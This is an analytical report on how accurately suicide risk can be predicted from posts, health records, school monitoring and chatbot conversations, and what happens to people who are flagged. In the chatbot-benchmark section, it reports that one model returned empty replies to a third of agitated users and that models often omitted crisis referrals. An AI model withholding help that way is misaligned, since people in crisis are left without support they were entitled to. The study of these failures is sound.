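*Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts* (Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, 2020) measured risk from users' own answers rather than raters' judgments. American adults recruited through a crowdsourcing site completed the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a validated screening questionnaire, and shared up to a year of Facebook posts. The analysis covered 83,292 posts by 1,002 people, each of whom had written at least ten. Of these people, 361 (36%) met the criterion for "general risk", which required at least a wish to be dead or suicidal thoughts. They included 132 people (13% of the sample) who met the criterion for "high risk" because they also reported a method, an intention or a plan.

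The researchers built two neural networks. One predicted suicide risk directly from posts and had an AUC of 0.62 for general risk and 0.63 for high risk. The other first estimated personality traits, then problems such as loneliness and constant worry, then depression and anxiety, and finally suicide risk. Training it required the participants' answers on all these subjects, but in the test it received only their posts. Its AUC was 0.75 for general risk and 0.70 for high risk.

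Neither figure depends on people announcing that they are suicidal. In one test, the second network correctly flagged 33 people. Their posts contained 72 uses of forms of "suicide", "kill" and "die", but only one directly concerned suicide. The others were phrases like "my back is killing me". Words about pain, illness and sadness were more typical of this group, while words about religion, family and celebrations were typical of people the network correctly did not flag.

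The figure for high risk is less certain than the 95% range of 0.690 to 0.707 given by Ophir and colleagues suggests. With only 132 high-risk people in the sample, a margin of about 0.05 on either side is more realistic. The participants answered the questionnaire once and nobody followed them afterwards, so the study tests whether posts reveal suicidal thoughts that people already report, but it can't show who will act on them.

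SAIPH is a system that scores Twitter posts for psychological states such as hopelessness. In a harder test, its developers applied it to two new groups, 159 students and 307 adults, who had answered survey questions about suicidal thoughts. According to García-Martínez and colleagues, it identified people with stronger suicidal thoughts with a combined AUC of 0.80, and its scores correlated weakly (0.27) with short-term changes in those thoughts.

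### Have researchers tested posts against attempts or deaths?

Only some of the people who die by suicide report suicidal thoughts beforehand. Zirikly and colleagues cite McHugh and colleagues' review of 70 studies, which found that 80% of patients who were not in psychiatric treatment and died by suicide had denied such thoughts when a general practitioner asked. A model that perfectly predicted people's answers to a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts would also miss those who deny having them.

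Coppersmith and colleagues (2018), who worked for a company that designs mental health analytics, used suicide attempts as the outcome. They found 547 people who had attempted suicide. Most had publicly mentioned a past attempt. Others had donated their accounts and given the dates of their attempts in a questionnaire, and relatives had donated the accounts of a few people who had died. For 418 of the 547, the team could collect posts from the six months before the attempt, an average of 473 posts per person. It paired each person with a control user of the same gender and about the same age.

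In cross-validation, the models caught between 70% and 85% of the people who went on to attempt suicide while wrongly flagging 10% of the controls. This is closer to prediction than any rating of a post, but several features of the sample suggest the models would do worse in practice. People who write publicly about a past attempt may differ from other users in how openly they discuss their lives, and a model can learn that difference. Almost everyone in the sample had survived. Most were aged 18 to 24, and about 78% were female, although men die by suicide considerably more often.

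The models did about as well with posts from three to six months before the attempt as with more recent ones. Coppersmith and colleagues concluded that they had detected a lasting tendency rather than an approaching crisis. That could be useful for offering someone treatment, but an emergency service could not use it to decide when to act.

In 2021, the CLPsych workshop ran a shared task on donated data of this kind. The data were too sensitive to send out, so teams worked inside a secure computing environment, described in *Community-level Research on Suicidality Prediction in a Secure Environment* (MacAvaney, Mittu and colleagues, 2021). The organisers' page lists the outcomes as suicide attempts and deaths, with a comparison group of people who had not made an attempt. One entry, *Using Psychologically-Informed Priors for Suicide Prediction in the CLPsych 2021 Shared Task*, reports AUCs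 between 0.68 and 0.84 on people its models had not seen. Its training set was small, and the wide range makes it hard to say how good the models were.

Both projects started from people with known suicide attempts and looked back at their posts. A stronger design would first score a large group for risk and then record who harmed themselves. The Durkheim project planned to do something like this with American veterans who agreed to share their Twitter, Facebook and LinkedIn posts over time. The project had no public results from those posts when *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter* described it.

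In *Reading Between the Signs*, Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025) used what users of a Dutch youth forum write and respond to as the basis for predicting whether they will later write a post expressing suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Their model had a balanced accuracy of 0.73. Because the outcome is a post, a young person who attempted suicide without writing about it would count as a negative.

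Some researchers have tried to predict suicide deaths for whole countries. Won, Myung and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting National Suicide Numbers with Social Media Data*, found that the amount of blogging about suicide and low mood in South Korea was strongly associated with the number of suicides between 2008 and 2010. Such a link might help a health ministry plan its services, but it can't show which bloggers were in danger, since the people who wrote the posts may not be the people who died.

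### Prediction from health records

The best evidence on how well suicide can be predicted comes from health systems, which can link their predictions to hospital admissions and death certificates for millions of people. Older methods did only slightly better than guessing. Franklin and colleagues (2017) reviewed more than 300 studies from five decades of research on risk factors, and Ophir and colleagues quote the resulting AUCs as 0.56 to 0.58.

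Models that combine many details from a patient's record can do much better. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports AUCs of 0.85 for attempts and 0.86 for deaths in the 90 days after a mental health appointment. Appointments with scores in the top 5% preceded 43% of the attempts and 48% of the deaths. But among patients in that top 5%, only 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by suicide.

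The models ranked patients almost equally well for both outcomes, but the two percentages differ about twentyfold because suicide attempts were much more common than suicide deaths. The published figures imply that about 0.6% of patients attempted suicide in the period and about 0.03% died by suicide. Patients in the top 5% of predicted risk had roughly nine or ten times the average risk of each outcome, so their risk of dying by suicide was still small.

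Other models have the same problem. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a review by Belsher and colleagues, assessed the accuracy of existing models and simulated what would happen if health systems used them. For most models, fewer than 1% of flagged patients would die by suicide, according to a summary by SMI Adviser, an American information service on serious mental illness.

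*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent review. It pooled 53 studies with 35 million records and excluded any that relied on self-reported outcomes. In the table, a cohort study follows everyone in a group, while a case-control study starts with people who had the outcome and chooses others for comparison.

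| Outcome and design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

Case-control studies, such as the study of suicide attempts by Coppersmith and colleagues, make models look far more accurate. Spittal and colleagues cite earlier criticism that this design overestimates accuracy. The 95% specificity partly reflects a convention of flagging the top 5% of scores, which the reviewers followed when a study offered a choice of thresholds. To calculate the positive predictive value for suicide, they assumed a base rate of 0.7%, the average in the cohort studies. That is about 50 times the yearly rate in the general population.

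Only three of the 53 studies were at low risk of bias. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are no better than the older risk scales and are not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who should get intensive treatment. More than half of the people who later died or came to hospital after harming themselves had been in the low-risk group.

In *How accurate are suicide risk prediction models?*, Whiting and Fazel critically examine three such reviews and note that doctors widely use prediction models for heart disease and cancer. A model can help a doctor weigh a patient's risk without making the decision. Whether it helps depends on how high the risk is among the people it flags.

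### How the base rate determines the share of false alarms

Positive predictive value follows from three numbers: the sensitivity (Se), the specificity (Sp) and the base rate (p). In a group of N people, N × p will have the outcome, and the model flags a share Se of them. The other N × (1 − p) will not, and the model wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags makes N cancel out and gives a form of Bayes' rule:

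PPV = (Se × p) ÷ (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

The same rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × Se ÷ (1 − Sp)

The last fraction is the positive likelihood ratio, which measures how much a flag should change our estimate of a person's risk. Spittal and colleagues found pooled ratios between 6.5 and 9.9.

Suppose that 14 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, which is close to the current American rate, and that a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Among a million people:

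| | Will die by suicide | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 112 | 49,993 | 50,105 |
| Not flagged | 28 | 949,867 | 949,895 |
| Total | 140 | 999,860 | 1,000,000 |

About 1 flag in 450 is correct, because a likelihood ratio of 16 (80 ÷ 5) raises the starting odds of about 1 to 7,140 to about 1 to 446. At the pooled sensitivity of 45% that Spittal and colleagues found, the model would flag only 63 of the 140 people, and about 1 flag in 800 would be correct. At 80% sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.99% for half of the flags to be correct. Schools that monitor students' writing have recorded many false alarms, as the next section describes.

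This calculation counts a flag as correct if the person dies by suicide at any time within a year. An emergency service would want to know who is in danger this week, when about three of the million will die. If the model rescored everyone each week with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would produce about 50,000 false flags and about two correct ones each week, so roughly 1 flag in 23,000 would be correct. Spittal and colleagues make a similar point about hospital patients. About 6.5% of people harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric ward, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks, when a prediction would be most useful.

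A smaller share of alarms are false when the group being screened has a higher base rate. The next table uses Spittal and colleagues' figures for a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, which is slightly better than the averages they found.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
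| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric ward | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The online equivalent is to look where people in distress gather. *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)* describes a Chinese project that ran its model on comments under the last message of a blogger who had died by suicide in 2012. By 2018 the message had more than 1.3 million comments, many from people who were thinking about suicide themselves. A flag there is much more likely to be correct than the same flag on an ordinary timeline, but the model would miss anyone who doesn't visit.

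Coppersmith and colleagues imagined screening 1,000 people, 6% of whom would go on to attempt suicide, but didn't say over what period. Their model would catch 84% of those people and wrongly flag 10% of the others. It would flag 144 people in total, and 35% of the flags would be correct. The 6% base rate is optimistic. According to SAMHSA's survey, 0.9% of American adults attempt suicide in a given year, and at that rate only 7% of the flags would be correct.

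### The same arithmetic for depression

Depression is far more common than suicide, so a weaker model for depression can have a higher positive predictive value than a stronger one for suicide. An example is the model from Eichstaedt and colleagues' study of Facebook posts, which had an AUC of 0.69. The example uses the same assumption as the earlier comparison with the PHQ-9, that scores follow bell curves of equal spread in people with and without depression.

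Let the two averages be d standard deviations apart. The difference between the score of a random person with depression and that of a random person without it then averages d and has a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its average. For an AUC of 0.69, d is 0.70. A specificity of 90% puts the cut-off 1.28 standard deviations above the average score of people without depression, which is 1.28 − 0.70 = 0.58 standard deviations above the average score of people with it. The sensitivity is the share of people with depression who score above the cut-off, about 28%.

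In Eichstaedt and colleagues' data, 16.7% of people had a recorded diagnosis of depression. Among 1,000 people with that base rate, the model would flag 47 people correctly and 83 wrongly, and it would miss 120 of the 167 people with depression. At a base rate of 5%, WHO's estimate for all adults, it would flag 14 correctly and 95 wrongly, so the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) would fall from 36% to 13%.

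By the same formula, the suicide model with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have an AUC of about 0.96. That is well above the 0.86 achieved in predicting deaths after outpatient visits, so the figure of 1 in 450 is optimistic.

The next table shows the effect of moving the depression model's cut-off among 10,000 people, of whom 500 have depression:

| Specificity | Right flags | Wrong flags | Missed | Positive predictive value |
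|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 222 | 1,900 | 278 | 10% |
| 90% | 140 | 950 | 360 | 13% |
| 95% | 86 | 475 | 414 | 15% |
| 99% | 26 | 95 | 474 | 21% |

Even at the strictest cut-off, the model wrongly flags nearly four people for every one it flags correctly, and it finds only about one in 20 of the people with depression. Changing the cut-off can't fix this, because the model is poor at separating people with depression from people without it.

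### Would the other people flagged still need help?

Supporters of screening can fairly object that many "false" alarms for suicide concern people in serious trouble. By SAMHSA's figures, about 53,000 in every million adults seriously thought about suicide in the past year, and 9,000 attempted it. If most of the 50,000 flags were for these people, few would be wasted.

To support this argument, researchers would have to show that the model finds people with suicidal thoughts, and the questionnaire studies suggest that it would find only some of them. If a model had Ophir and colleagues' AUC of 0.75 and the bell-curve assumption held, then at 95% specificity it would correctly flag about 13,000 of the 53,000 people with suicidal thoughts and wrongly flag about 47,000 others. Roughly 1 flag in 5 would be right, which is far better than 1 in 450. The true figure could be somewhat different,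 because the study's criterion also included people who only wished to be dead.

Under this argument, a flag would mean that someone may be having suicidal thoughts now, and a school or platform could not present it as a forecast of death. There would also have to be enough help for about 60,000 people, many of whom had not asked for any.

### Does a gentle response make errors acceptable?

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what follows a flag. Let B be the average benefit of responding to a person who was correctly flagged and H the average harm of responding to one who was not. Responding does more good than harm if

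PPV × B > (1 − PPV) × H

If only 1 flag in 450 is correct, the benefit of a correct flag has to be about 450 times the harm of a false one for flagging to do more good than harm. A helpline message might meet that condition, but a police visit is much less likely to. Coppersmith and colleagues similarly suggest that 10% false alarms may be acceptable if a flag only reminds a doctor to ask the patient about suicide, but that 2% might suit a flag that leads to a consultation with a psychologist.

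The response to an alarm must work as well as do little harm. Showing that it prevents deaths is hard because suicide is rare even among flagged people. Suppose a response prevented a fifth of the suicides among people with a 1 in 450 risk. A randomised trial with the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level) would need roughly 160,000 flagged people in each group. Trials could more easily measure attempts, suicidal thoughts or whether people sought help, but improvements in those would not prove that the response prevented deaths.

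Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation of when targeted treatment would be cost-effective. At a specificity of 95%, the test needed a sensitivity of at least 17% for regular follow-up contact to be cost-effective, and at least 36% for cognitive behavioural therapy. The pooled models pass both thresholds. The reviewers object that a test with a sensitivity below 50% misses most of the people who will harm themselves, so they would not get the treatment. For patients who come to hospital after self-harm, the reviewers recommend assessing everyone's needs and offering effective aftercare without first sorting patients by risk.

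A similar objection applies online. If a message is harmless enough to send to 50,000 people by mistake, a platform could perhaps show it to everyone without analysing anyone's posts. A model is useful only if the message works better when targeted, or if only a limited number of people can receive the response, as with a call from a counsellor.

### What a second stage of review can add

In most proposals, a person reviews the cases a model flags before anyone acts on them. Suppose reviewers receive the 50,105 flags from the suicide example, pass on 80% of the correct ones and dismiss 90% of the false ones. That leaves 90 correct flags and 4,999 false ones, so about 1 in 57 of the remaining flags is correct. Sensitivity falls, because reviewers don't see the 28 people the model missed and they wrongly dismiss another 22. The two stages together find 64% of the people who will die.

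Real reviewers would probably be less accurate than that. *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment* tested how well clinicians' judgements predicted suicide attempts among 1,818 high-risk patients, about 22% of whom attempted suicide within six months. The clinicians' AUC was 0.67 for attempts within one month and 0.60 within six. If reviewers of social media flags had an AUC of 0.67 and again dismissed 90% of the false flags, they would pass on only about a quarter of the correct ones. That would leave about 29 correct flags and 4,999 false ones, so about 1 in 175 would be correct, and the whole process would miss four out of five deaths.

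The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If both read the same posts, a bleak joke that misled the model may also mislead the reviewer, and the review will remove fewer errors. Reviewers do better if they have information that the model lacked, but the most useful information usually comes from talking to the person. That would mean contacting nearly 50,000 people who were not going to die by suicide, so the conversation has to be safe and acceptable to them.

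Staff time is also a limit. At half an hour each, 50,000 reviews would take 25,000 hours, or about 15 people working full time for a year. With weekly scoring, that many flags would arrive every week. Zirikly and colleagues expect simple yes-or-no screening to flag far more people than clinicians can handle, so systems in their task graded the degree of risk. A graded score helps reviewers decide whom to see first only if people with higher scores are more likely to come to harm, and ratings by crowd workers can't show that.

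## What has happened to people who were flagged?

Most of the flags described so far existed only in research data, and nobody acted on them. But Facebook, school monitoring companies and chatbot developers act on theirs. Their software scans what people write, a person usually reviews at least some of the flags, and the reviewer may alert someone else.

| System | What the software scans | Who reviews a flag | Who may receive an alert |
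|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Posts, comments and live video | Meta employees | Emergency services |
| School monitoring | Files, emails and chats on school accounts | Company reviewers at some firms, then school officials | School officials, sometimes police |
| ChatGPT | Conversations | A small trained team | Parents of a linked teenager, or an adult's chosen contact |
| Meta AI | Teenagers' conversations | Human reviewers | Parents who use Instagram's supervision tools |

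These organisations sometimes publish how many alerts they raised, but rarely how many were correct. Much of what we know about the people flagged comes from police reports, court papers and local journalism, which are more likely to record a rescue or a bad mistake than an uneventful phone call.

### Facebook's calls to the police

In March 2017, Facebook began testing software in the United States that scanned posts and comments for phrases that might signal an impending suicide. That November it announced an expansion to other countries but disclosed few technical details, according to Fortune's *How Facebook Plans to Use Artificial Intelligence to Help Prevent Suicide* (2017). Facebook said in its announcement, *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017), that the system also covered live video and had led to more than 100 "wellness checks" in a month. In a wellness check, police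 or other responders visit someone to find out whether they are safe.

Card (2018), a product director at Facebook, explained the method in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*:

1. Classifiers score the text of a post and the comments below it by how closely they resemble cases that reviewers have already confirmed.
2. A random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, combines these scores with the hour and the day of the week. Experts had told the company that the early hours and Sundays were common times for suicidal thoughts.
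3. A trained employee reads each flagged post. If the writer seems to be at risk, Facebook shows them helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend. If the danger seems imminent, it may contact the local authorities.

Early versions flagged too many harmless posts to be useful. The engineers had few examples of suicidal posts and an almost unlimited supply of other posts, so a model could score well just by detecting words such as "kill" and "die". It would flag "I have so much homework I want to kill myself." The team improved the model by training it on a narrower set of harmless posts, which users had reported as suicidal but reviewers had judged not to be. These contained the same alarming words, so the model had to use context to distinguish them from suicidal posts.

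The labels were therefore the reviewers' decisions, much like the crowd workers' ratings of Reddit users, not records of who came to harm. Comments on the posts were also an important signal. Card writes that "Tell me where you are" tended to appear under the most serious posts, and "I'm here for you" under less urgent ones. Such a model has less information to use when someone's friends never reply, although that person may need outside help the most.

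By November 2018, Facebook's software had produced 3,500 reports to emergency responders in a year, about ten a day, not counting those prompted by worried users. According to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), Facebook would not reveal how many of these were real emergencies. Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, argued that too much detail could let people "play games with the system". That is a reason to keep the warning phrases secret, but Facebook could publish the share of correct alarms without revealing them.

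The best-known outside check of Facebook's programme was a New York Times review of four police reports, which suggested that the programme did not always work as intended, according to a summary by Advisory Board (2019). In one case in Natasha Singer's article, police in South Carolina, with Facebook's help, found a man who was streaming a suicide attempt. In two others, Facebook's call came too late. In the fourth, a woman in Ohio told an officer that she was not thinking of suicide, but he insisted that she go to hospital for an evaluation. Most of the police departments could not say whether software or another user had first noticed the post, so the four cases are better evidence of what follows a call than of the model's accuracy.

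Critics have objected mainly to the use of police. One told the Daily Dot that some people with serious mental illness already have a distorted sense of reality, and that it could be "really, really damaging" for them to learn that a company was watching them and calling the police. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* adds that Facebook drew criticism for failing to address anti-Black racism in American policing. It also found no public research on the programme's accuracy or effectiveness, and little information about what a wellness check involves, including whether Facebook shares the person's location with responders. Davis had told NPR that the company used AI to locate a flagged person so that it could contact the right emergency team.

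Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, still runs the programme. Its *Suicide prevention* describes much the same procedure for Facebook and Instagram, and software also decides which reports employees read first. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) reports more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025, about 52 a day. That figure seems to include posts that users reported, so it is not comparable to the 3,500 from 2018. Meta says that wellness checks have saved lives, which is plausible because some of the people involved were streaming an attempt. It does not estimate how many lives were saved or say how many visits were unnecessary.

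### School monitoring in the United States

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to look for signs that students might hurt themselves or others, as Lurye (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. The software monitors what students write on school accounts and devices, including chats they believe are private, and can capture text they delete. At a Florida school that was trying out Lightspeed Alert, two students typed something threatening about a teacher and then erased it. A fellow student said "they were taken away like five minutes later".

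To find out what these companies offer, O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) searched two databases of school suppliers and analysed the websites of the 14 companies they found, in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*:

| What the company's website reports | Companies (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring at all hours, outside school as well as in it | 12 |
| Using AI to flag students' activity | 10 |
| A human team that reviews flags | 6 |
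| Company staff who respond to crises, including by calling police at their discretion | 2 |

The figures come from what companies chose to advertise, so a firm could have reviewers and not mention them. If the websites are accurate, most of these companies leave school employees to sort real emergencies from false alarms. O'Daffer and Bloss also point out that students whose only computer belongs to the school are monitored more than classmates who have their own.

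#### Lawrence, Kansas

The most detailed public record of false alarms comes from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, which started using the monitoring software Gaggle in November 2023. The Associated Press used a public records request to obtain data on more than 1,200 alerts over ten months. School officials had judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, and homework had set off more than 200. One student told the AP that Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

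The one-third accuracy figure covers all 1,200 Gaggle alerts, including those for nudity and threats of violence, so the accuracy of suicide alerts alone could be higher or lower. In one case, officials called students from a photography class to the principal's office over suspected nudity. Gaggle had already removed the pictures from their school accounts, and the students could show that the alert was false only because some of them had kept copies. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce such mistakes.

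Officials were also judging whether an alert deserved attention, which is a much easier standard to meet than correctly predicting harm. An alert about a student's despairing diary entry would count as correct even if the student was never going to attempt suicide. This helps explain why the share of useful alerts in Lawrence was so much higher than the 1 in 450 calculated earlier for deaths by suicide.

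The data cannot show how many students in distress the software missed. Student journalists wrote test messages about self-harm, and Gaggle failed to detect some of them, according to Smith in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*. A few tests cannot show how often Gaggle misses such messages, but they show that a school should not assume a student is well because there was no alert.

District officials defended the software, saying it had caught dozens of cases in which suicide or violence seemed imminent. One school board member argued in 2024 that the trade-off served "the greater good". If dozens means between 24 and 100, and all the cases fell in the ten months covered by the data, imminent threats made up between 2% and 8% of the alerts. A district could reasonably think that worthwhile if checking the other alerts took only some staff time, but it is harder to defend if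 those alerts led to lost files and students being called to the principal's office.

#### Polk County, Florida

A false alarm in Lawrence usually went no further than a school official. In Polk County, Florida, a district with more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. Of these, 72 led to involuntary hospitalisation under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others.

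About one alert in seven ended with a child in hospital against their will. The figures do not show how many of these decisions were mistaken. Some of the 72 children may have been about to attempt suicide, and the hospital may have saved their lives. Others may have made a remark that an adult took too seriously. To tell these cases apart, someone would need to examine what the clinicians found and what happened to the children afterwards.

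Even a justified hospitalisation can do harm. Sam Boyd, a lawyer with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging rather than helpful for their mental health. A child who has been through it may be less willing to tell an adult about suicidal thoughts later.

The number of alerts also seems small for such a large district. If half of the students were aged 12 to 17 and resembled the adolescents in SAMHSA's national survey, about 1,450 of them would report a suicide attempt each year. The safety programme received about 125 alerts a year, so even if each concerned a different student who was going to attempt suicide, it would have heard about fewer than one in ten. (Schools may have handled other alerts themselves and passed on only the most serious.)

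#### Arrests for threats

The same software scans for signs of violence as well as distress, so a flag can also lead to an arrest. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee wrote in a school chat that on Thursday "we kill all the Mexico's", after her friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her "Mexican". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she could not speak to her parents until the next day. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, required her to see a psychologist for an assessment, and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

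Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so both the law and the software contributed to this outcome. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment". Gaggle can design its alerts for early, gentle intervention, but it does not control how a school or a state responds to them.

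#### The 2025 exposure of student records

Monitoring software saves a copy of what a student wrote to document an alert, and other people may later see it. In March 2025 the Seattle Times and the Associated Press reported that the school district in Vancouver, Washington, had accidentally given their reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents when answering a records request about its monitoring. Students had written about depression, suicide, bullying and eating disorders. The saved screenshots had no password protection, so anyone with the link could read them.

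The reporters had asked only about the surveillance programme, and they did not publish the students' names. But the incident shows that a correct alert can also harm a student, for example if school employees learn from it about a teenager's sexuality when the teenager has not told anyone at home. Reducing false alarms would not prevent this harm, because the privacy risk comes from collecting and storing the text.

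### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, arguing that it has violated their First Amendment right to free speech and their Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches. Several are student journalists who object that officials could read their work before publication. The district agreed in April 2024 to exempt them from monitoring, but the students say it never did.

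Later in 2025 the district asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. Smith found that the district's filings did not mention its switch to ManagedMethods, a competitor that scans the same kinds of files, emails and accounts. The superintendent said the change was meant to save money. The district had been paying Gaggle $53,000 a year and expected to save about $35,000. It has also argued that it needs such software to comply with federal law, including the Children's Internet Protection Act, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026).

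The student journalists then asked for contracts and internal messages about the switch, and waited months for a meaningful response. In April 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil found that the district had broken the Kansas Open Records Act and ordered it to release the records. On 1 June she ruled that the district had not acted in good faith, calling its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing", and ordered it to pay the students' legal fees for the dispute. She later set the amount at more than $113,000, as Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*.

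These rulings concern the district's secrecy about its monitoring. They do not decide the main question in the case, which is whether the monitoring is constitutional. The court has scheduled a jury trial to begin on 4 January 2027. A verdict on Lawrence's programme might depend on features that other districts' programmes lack, such as the reading of journalists' unpublished work.

### Chatbots that detect suicidal conversations

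People now tell chatbots things they might once have posted or kept to themselves. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, described her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before her death, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend (NPR, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, 2026). Cases like hers are a strong argument for alerts, because no one else knew about the suicidal thoughts.

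OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week by September 2026. At the 2025 rate, that would be at least 1.5 million people a week. The true number is uncertain. OpenAI says such conversations are difficult to detect and that catching a useful share of them means accepting some false positives, which are hard to avoid when looking for something rare. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI also writes that some content got past its blocks because the classifier underestimated how serious it was.

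Reviewing 1.5 million people's conversations each week, at five minutes per person, would take 125,000 hours, or more than 3,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI's alerts to families cover a much smaller group, teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes a review by specially trained staff, who contact the parents if they see signs of acute distress. The company accepts that it will sometimes alert parents when there is no danger. When the feature began, parents could expect an alert hours after the conversation, and OpenAI might call the police if it could not reach them, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death*.

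*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a similar option that OpenAI has offered adults since May 2026. A user nominates a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Reviewers then aim to decide within an hour whether to send the alert. The alert says only that self-harm came up in a worrying way and includes no part of the chat.

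This design avoids several problems with school monitoring because the user agrees in advance, knows when an alert may be coming, and chooses who receives it. But it doesn't help people who have not signed up, and someone who hides suicidal thoughts from everyone they know may be the least likely to name a contact. Chatterjee also reported that a person already in crisis might struggle to set up the feature (*NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, 2026).

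Meta introduced alerts for its own chatbot in July 2026. If a teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, a reviewer checks it and the company notifies parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. In ambiguous cases Meta sends the alert, accepting that some will be unnecessary. It was also building a way to contact emergency services about adults and teenagers who seem at imminent risk. Meta did not say in its announcement how accurate the detection was.

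#### Tests of what chatbots tell people in crisis

Most people who mention suicide to a chatbot will not trigger an alert to anyone, so the chatbot's reply is the main response they get. On 9 October 2026, TIME reported that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help (Nix, 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). That description fits *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that the company Scale AI published the same month. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, along with checklists of what a good reply would contain. Three language models rated the replies of 25 models against these checklists, and their ratings agreed with clinicians' at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

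The median model met 71% of the checklist, weighted by importance, and the best met 88%. In 35% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one recommended step for getting help, such as naming a particular crisis service.

This is less alarming than TIME's headline suggests. The researchers examined 200 of these incomplete replies and found that the model had offered some route to human help in 94.5% of the conversations and had named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. If that sample is typical, models offered no such route in about 2% of the conversations where they recognised the crisis. However, these figures exclude conversations where the model did not fully recognise the crisis, which were about a third of the total, judging by the published counts.

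A safety filter can also respond to the wrong signal. One of the 25 models returned no text in 34% of conversations where the user grew more agitated, but in under 1% of those where the user described a suicide plan. Under many older safety tests, an empty reply would count as a success because it contains nothing harmful. Rein and colleagues count it as a failure because the user gets no help.

The benchmark's limits make small differences between models hard to interpret. Longer replies tended to score higher, partly because they can meet more items on a checklist. Most conversations had only one or three messages from the user, and clinicians wrote them in advance, so they could not show how a real person would react. Rein and colleagues do not claim that a high score means fewer people come to harm.

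Newer AI models seem to respond better when users are in obvious crisis. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. It found significant improvement in these cases, but the models still sometimes responded poorly in less clear ones, such as requests for stories or role-play about suicide.

### Evidence that acting on a flag helps

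Accounts of lives saved deserve to be taken seriously. When police interrupt a suicide attempt that someone is streaming, there is little doubt about what they prevented, at least for that night. The effect of most alerts is less clear. Suppose a school finds a worrying message and calls the parents, and the student is alive a year later. The alert may have saved the student's life, but a friend might have told a teacher the next day anyway, or the student might never have made an attempt.

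In 2023 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, a review by Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues of tools used in schools. School staff told the team that alerts had identified at-risk students they would otherwise have missed. But the review found little evidence about benefits or risks, and no comprehensive research on how the programmes affect youth suicide prevention. In 2025 O'Daffer and Bloss still described a shortage of research on effectiveness. The staff accounts suggest that the tools can find students whom nobody had noticed, but to help them a school also needs counsellors with time to see them.

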